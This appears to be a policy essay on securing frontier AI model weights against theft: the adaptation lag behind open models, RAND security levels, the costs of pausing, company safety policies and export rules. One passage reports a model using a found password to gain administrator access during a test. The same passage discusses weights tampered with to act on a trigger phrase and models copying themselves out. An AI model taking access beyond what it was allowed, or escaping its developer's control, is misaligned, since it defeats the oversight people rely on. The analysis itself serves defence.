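A software company can write a patch once and send it to every user for almost nothing, although some users will be slow to install it. A vaccine requires trials, factories and a dose for each person. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. That is longer than most of the measured lags for open-weight models, and vaccine developers can't start work on a vaccine for a particular pathogen until they know what it is.

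Some other defences could come sooner. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can tighten screening of DNA orders and track dangerous materials now, before anyone knows which model helps with which pathogen. They can also stockpile masks, which work against many airborne diseases.

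Suppose a full set of biological defences takes three years and the lag is six months. Defenders then have to start two and a half years before any frontier model is dangerous. Doubling the lag to 12 months would still mean starting two years before. Better weight security can't close a gap of that size. Starting early matters much more, which is a good reason to act on forecasts, as Toner suggests.

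The likely attacker also differs between hacking and biological weapons. States routinely hack for espionage, so a state that steals a good hacking model will probably use it immediately, and potential victims will lose much of their buffer. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about who would use biological weapons, the buffer for those weapons mainly protects against terrorists, and a secret theft by a state leaves most of that protection in place.

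The exception is when a state steals a model and then fails to keep it secure. The original developer can't vet the staff or repair the software on a foreign government's network, and a disgruntled official or a criminal gang might copy the model from there. SL3 at the developer wouldn't prevent this, because only stronger security could have stopped the state's theft. Apart from that risk, the buffer gives a developer a better reason to aim for SL5 when its model can break into well-defended networks than when it can help a novice make a pathogen.

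## What state-proof security costs, and who has promised or required it

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SL5 would cost an AI company. Delay would probably be a greater burden than spending on guards, hardware and security staff. Researchers work more slowly when fewer of them can use a model directly or discuss how it works, and a company that stops to rebuild its systems loses some of its lead over rivals who are only months behind.

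### Karnofsky's case that it would mean pausing

Holden Karnofsky argues that Anthropic couldn't protect its weights from states within about two years without pausing development or doing something with a similar effect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes this as a pause "potentially for years", or measures such as deploying models only in very limited settings. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the old policy's highest thresholds within those two years, and most people took the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once the thresholds were crossed.

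He didn't think a pause by one company would achieve much. Some companies close behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity, so he rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather cooperate. He also doubted that a pause would alarm governments into acting. In the "grey zone", a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but can't yet show that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025 over the risk of its models helping novices make weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work in the grey zone might seem to be raising a false alarm.

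Karnofsky also questions whether weights are the best thing to protect. In working to meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave its network. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected dull, general security work that would have protected much more than the weights. This objection is serious because the research methods and unpublished flaw reports on a developer's network may be worth more to a thief than a model that others will soon match.

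His argument depends on how long the pause would have to be. Suppose a state's laboratories trail the leading company by six months and a domestic rival trails it by three. If the state steals every new model, the state stays level with the leader. If the leader instead pauses and no models are stolen afterwards, it keeps its original lead minus the length of the pause.

| What the leading company does | Lead over the state | Lead over the domestic rival |
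|---|---|---|
| Keeps working while the state steals every model | None | 3 months |
| Pauses for six weeks, then prevents all thefts | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Pauses for three months, then prevents all thefts | 3 months | None |
| Pauses for six months, then prevents all thefts | None | 3 months behind |
| Pauses for a year, then prevents all thefts | 6 months behind | 9 months behind |

A pause longer than the lag therefore leaves the company in a worse position against the state than if it had let the state steal everything. If state-proof security requires a pause of years, Karnofsky is right that one company shouldn't attempt it to protect its lead, but a pause of weeks could be well worth it.

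The table overstates the benefit of security in one respect, because it ignores the possibility that the state steals from the domestic rival. In that case, a six-week pause leaves the leader only six weeks ahead of the state. But laboratories that distil the leader's models might slow down when it does, and the pause would then reduce its lead by less than the table shows.

### Brundage's case for guarding a few files

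Brundage had argued for weight security a year earlier, against people he calls "security doomers", who think that keeping out sophisticated state attackers is either impossible or too disruptive to be worth trying. He accepts that a company couldn't tolerate measures that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. He also thinks that protecting most research ideas would cost too much, since employees carry them in their heads.

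Weights are easier to protect because the files are huge and hardly anyone needs a copy, since even researchers can usually work with a model by sending it requests. Brundage compares weights to the private keys behind the certificates that let browsers recognise genuine websites. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, but very few handle them. He imagines a data centre where several people must approve any transfer of weights, and devices at both ends of each cable let through only expected kinds of traffic.

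The size of the weights protects them most when little other data needs to leave the building. Copying 2 terabytes of weights over a connection that sends out 100 kilobytes a second takes 231 days. That is longer than most of the measured lags, so an open-weight model might catch up before the thief had the whole file. But a commercial service that produces a million tokens a second sends out about 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that traffic to hide the weights would need less than six days. A thief might also compress the weights, with some loss of quality.

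Speed limits are therefore much more promising for an unreleased model with a few hundred internal users than for one that serves millions of customers. That is fortunate, because stealing an unreleased model gives a thief the longest head start.

Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model cost far more than recreating it. This gets easier as capabilities spread. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $170 million to reproduce a year later, so security would not need to impose as high a cost on the thief. However, a state that wants the model now may pay much more to steal it than it would cost to reproduce later.

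The main weakness in his case is that some of the technology wasn't ready when he wrote. He considers confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is working on it, an important part of weight security. He says that, by all accounts, the available versions couldn't handle production-size models, and nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. He wants governments to pay for the development and testing, since every company could use the results.

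Karnofsky and Brundage disagree less than it first appears. Karnofsky asks what one company can do within two years without pausing, while Brundage asks what security companies and governments could build together for the few models that need it. A person could consistently think that a company shouldn't promise to pause alone and that the shared work should have started already.

### What Anthropic's delay shows about cost

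Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights and other intellectual property. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

In November, Amodei said the delay would be at least six weeks, with training moved from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He said Anthropic would use the time for alignment as well as security, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is half the lead over the domestic rival in the table above.

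The delay probably set progress back by less than six weeks, though. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, and the company announced two new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knows when training was due to start and when it does start, so outsiders can't verify the delay. The post still argues that there was some delay, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

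Anthropic used part of the time to build highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which is close to what Brundage proposed. Mathur reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and began replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Software written in-house has flaws too, however. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others.

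Which RAND level the new clusters reach is unclear, so we can infer little from this about what reaching SL5 would take. But it suggests that a leading company can make considerable improvements in weeks. The delay may end up being longer, since Amodei promised to extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

It also qualifies Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

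### What SL3 or SL4 buys instead

SL3 should stop criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees, who might otherwise sell or publish a model and end the adaptation buffer. For weapons that terrorists are more likely to use than states are, SL3 may therefore provide most of the benefit of state-proof security at a fraction of the cost.

To steal a model protected at SL4, a state would probably have to make it one of its few top priorities, at the expense of some other target, and might decide the model wasn't worth it. An operation that SL4 should stop costs up to $10 million, while one that only SL5 might stop costs up to $1 billion. If Banerjee's guess that a stolen model might sell for $100 million is about right, a state would pay for the first kind of operation but not the second. The model is worth even less if others will soon match it, so SL4 may then be close to state-proof in practice.

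But intelligence services reuse their tools and infrastructure, so an additional operation may cost them much less than $1 billion. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could also be worth far more than $100 million to a state with strong laboratories. SL5 makes the most sense for such a model, while SL4 could be enough for one that only crosses a fixed weapons threshold.

### Tampering and models that copy themselves

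Some benefits of security hardly shrink as capabilities spread. An intruder who can change a model's weights could make it leak customers' data or write subtly flawed software when its input contains a particular phrase. The victims would be harmed just as much if another company had published an equally capable model. Tampering also becomes more dangerous as more people rely on the model.

The measures that prevent theft don't necessarily prevent tampering. A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop an intruder from bringing in a small file that alters the model's behaviour. The developer also needs to control who can change the weights and check that the model it is running is the one it approved.

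A model might also copy its own weights to a computer its developer doesn't control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by misaligned models. Hindustan Times reports that four Anthropic models reached real outside systems during tests after a testing partner left internet access on by mistake. One found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access. It was trying to complete an impossible task, not to escape, but a model trying to escape could use the same skills.

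Diffusion reduces this benefit a little, because once equally capable open models exist, many copies are already outside their developers' control. But most of those copies do what their users ask. A model that escapes to pursue its own aims is a different problem, particularly if it is more capable than anything defenders have.

Preventing a model from escaping may not require SL5, since the model would be acting as an insider and SL3 already covers ordinary insiders. However, a model that can defeat a hardened network is more skilled than most employees, and it would be attacking from inside. As models get better at hacking, the risk of escape may become a stronger reason for high security than the risk of theft by states.

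### What Anthropic has promised since February 2026

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing if adequate protections weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

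Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, appears to be the latest. Three of its thresholds matter most for weight security.

| A model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
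| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research and log all critical AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on insiders, including the chief executive |

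Anthropic's SL4 recommendation is not a promise. The company says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The changelog lists no change to the SL4 recommendation in versions 3.1 to 3.4, which mainly revised the thresholds and the rules for reporting and outside review.

The second threshold replaced the one for state weapons programmes. It applies if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The weapon must also be capable of at least as much harm as Covid-19. The baseline is still the AI of 2023, so the spread of capabilities doesn't affect whether a model crosses the threshold.

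The third threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its normal rate, as long as automation is plausibly the cause and progress is likely to accelerate further. Version 3.4 clarified that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have slowed a lot without AI tools.

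Anthropic recommends that developers show that stealing weights wouldn't make even users backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 seems inconsistent with this recommendation, because a leading state could probably defeat it if it tried hard enough.

The explanation may be that Anthropic wants security to depend on who is outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies and states that follow such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If China joined, for example, developers could plan for weaker thieves and SL4 might be enough, but if it stayed outside, they would seem to need something closer to SL5. But a state could follow the safety rules and still steal a model for commercial or military reasons.

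### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the automated-research threshold. Its filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this conclusion on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on current models. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, meets the threshold, though it is unsure.

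METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's July models could plausibly have crossed it already, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they hadn't.

By Anthropic's reasoning, the industry should now have security around SL4. If the Financial Times was right to put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, neither company had that level of security at the time of the report. Under the old policy, such a shortfall would have put Anthropic under pressure to stop.

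It might also have made Anthropic less willing to say the threshold had been met. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure under the old policy to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the alternative was a damaging pause. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call. The November announcement fits his view that companies assess risk more honestly when a finding of high risk doesn't automatically stop their work. But nobody can know what Anthropic would have announced under the old rules.

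### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy sets out what the company will do in three situations. The appendix defines a model as "highly capable" if it crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
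| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if a poorly protected competitor is close behind, which may well be the case now. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Its delay in November, which it didn't present as an obligation under the policy, shows that it can act on such a statement.

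The first promise is also limited by the size of Anthropic's lead, because each month of delay uses up a month of it. A three-month lead would allow a delay of three months at most. That may be enough time to improve its computing clusters, but not to do the years of work that Karnofsky associated with state-proof security.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made similar allowances for competitors. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's security level 2 for models that give significant help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. It added that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across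 the field adopt similar protocols".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a narrower exception. OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep them "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

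OpenAI's exception is the hardest to abuse, because it requires a specific event and sets a minimum. Google DeepMind's wording could excuse a company as soon as it thinks its rivals aren't doing enough. Anthropic's own plan, by contrast, doesn't depend on competitors, and their behaviour can only add to what Anthropic has promised.

### A US rule tied to the best open model

For a few months in 2025, the US government tried to put a similar idea into law. In January, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides limiting chip exports, the rule created an export-control category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies.

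The rule didn't control published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. As open models improved, it would have stopped covering older closed models. It would therefore have controlled a model for roughly as long as stealing it gave a thief a head start.

This is an elegant way to account for diffusion, but it depends on what "powerful" means. If the government had compared models by general ability, it might have stopped controlling a closed model that had a dangerous skill no open model could match, such as building the browser exploits that Kimi K3 couldn't. Comparing models one capability at a time would avoid this, but the government would need much better tests, particularly for biology.

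Export controls also don't protect weights by themselves. They can stop a company from moving a model to an insecure data centre abroad, but they don't stop hackers, who ignore licensing rules.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that the rule treated as second-tier. These objections concerned the rule as a whole, so they don't show that anyone rejected the link to open models.

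The same idea appears in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to protecting their most capable models from theft, except for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one that anybody can download. The code is voluntary and doesn't require SL5, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

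### Whether comparing with rivals lowers everyone's protection

A developer's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other developers' models already make possible. If every developer considers only its marginal risk, each may find that it adds little, even as the total risk becomes large. Suppose each company will publish a model that gives 10 per cent more help with weapons than the best one already available. After ten such releases, the available help would be about 2.6 times as great, although no company had exceeded its 10 per cent limit.

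OpenAI's gpt-oss models show how this could happen. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, giving up weight security for them entirely. Before releasing them, it trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and compared the result with o3, its own closed model, and with other developers' open-weight models. The retrained model did worse than o3 and didn't reach the framework's High threshold. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but OpenAI concluded that it didn't substantially advance what such models could do.

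The next developer could now make the same comparison with gpt-oss among the existing models. It would have a slightly higher baseline, and so would the developer after that.

However, OpenAI checked the model against a fixed threshold as well as comparing it with other open models. A fixed threshold doesn't rise when competitors release something better. In biology, the High threshold compares what novices can do using the model with what they could do using 2021 tools. The release would be a much clearer example of the ratchet if the model had crossed that threshold and OpenAI had published it anyway because others had already released models that crossed it.

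A similar process could lower security for closed models. Suppose one company protects its models at SL4 and another protects equally dangerous models at SL2. A rule like OpenAI's would let the first company reduce its security until it was only slightly better than the second's. The reductions would stop there, but security across the industry would then be close to that of its weakest member.

Defenders of marginal reasoning reply that SL4 protection at the first company achieves little if a state can steal an equally useful model from the second, as the earlier calculation for four laboratories showed. The first company might reduce risk more by spending the money on other safety work or on helping the second company improve its security.

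The reply is right about a single theft, but it leaves out how companies influence each other. In Amodei's account, candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. If he is right, a company that keeps SL4 might eventually get its rivals to adopt it, and would give up that influence by dropping to their level. He bases this on experience rather than measurement, and he has an obvious interest in believing it.

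Anthropic tries to limit the ratchet through disclosure. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the risk report. In any case, Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total.

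These rules make it harder for the company to hide the total risk, but they don't require anyone to reduce it. Only a rule that applies to every developer could do that. Amodei now wants the law to require companies to assess security risks before they train a new frontier model, and to let regulators block training if the risk is unacceptable. If all American companies had to meet the same security standard, a delay wouldn't make any of them lose its lead over the others. They would still lose time to Chinese laboratories, so the further behind those laboratories are, the stricter the standard can sensibly be. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months in general. Even if he is right, the gap is too small for a delay of years unless China accepts one too.
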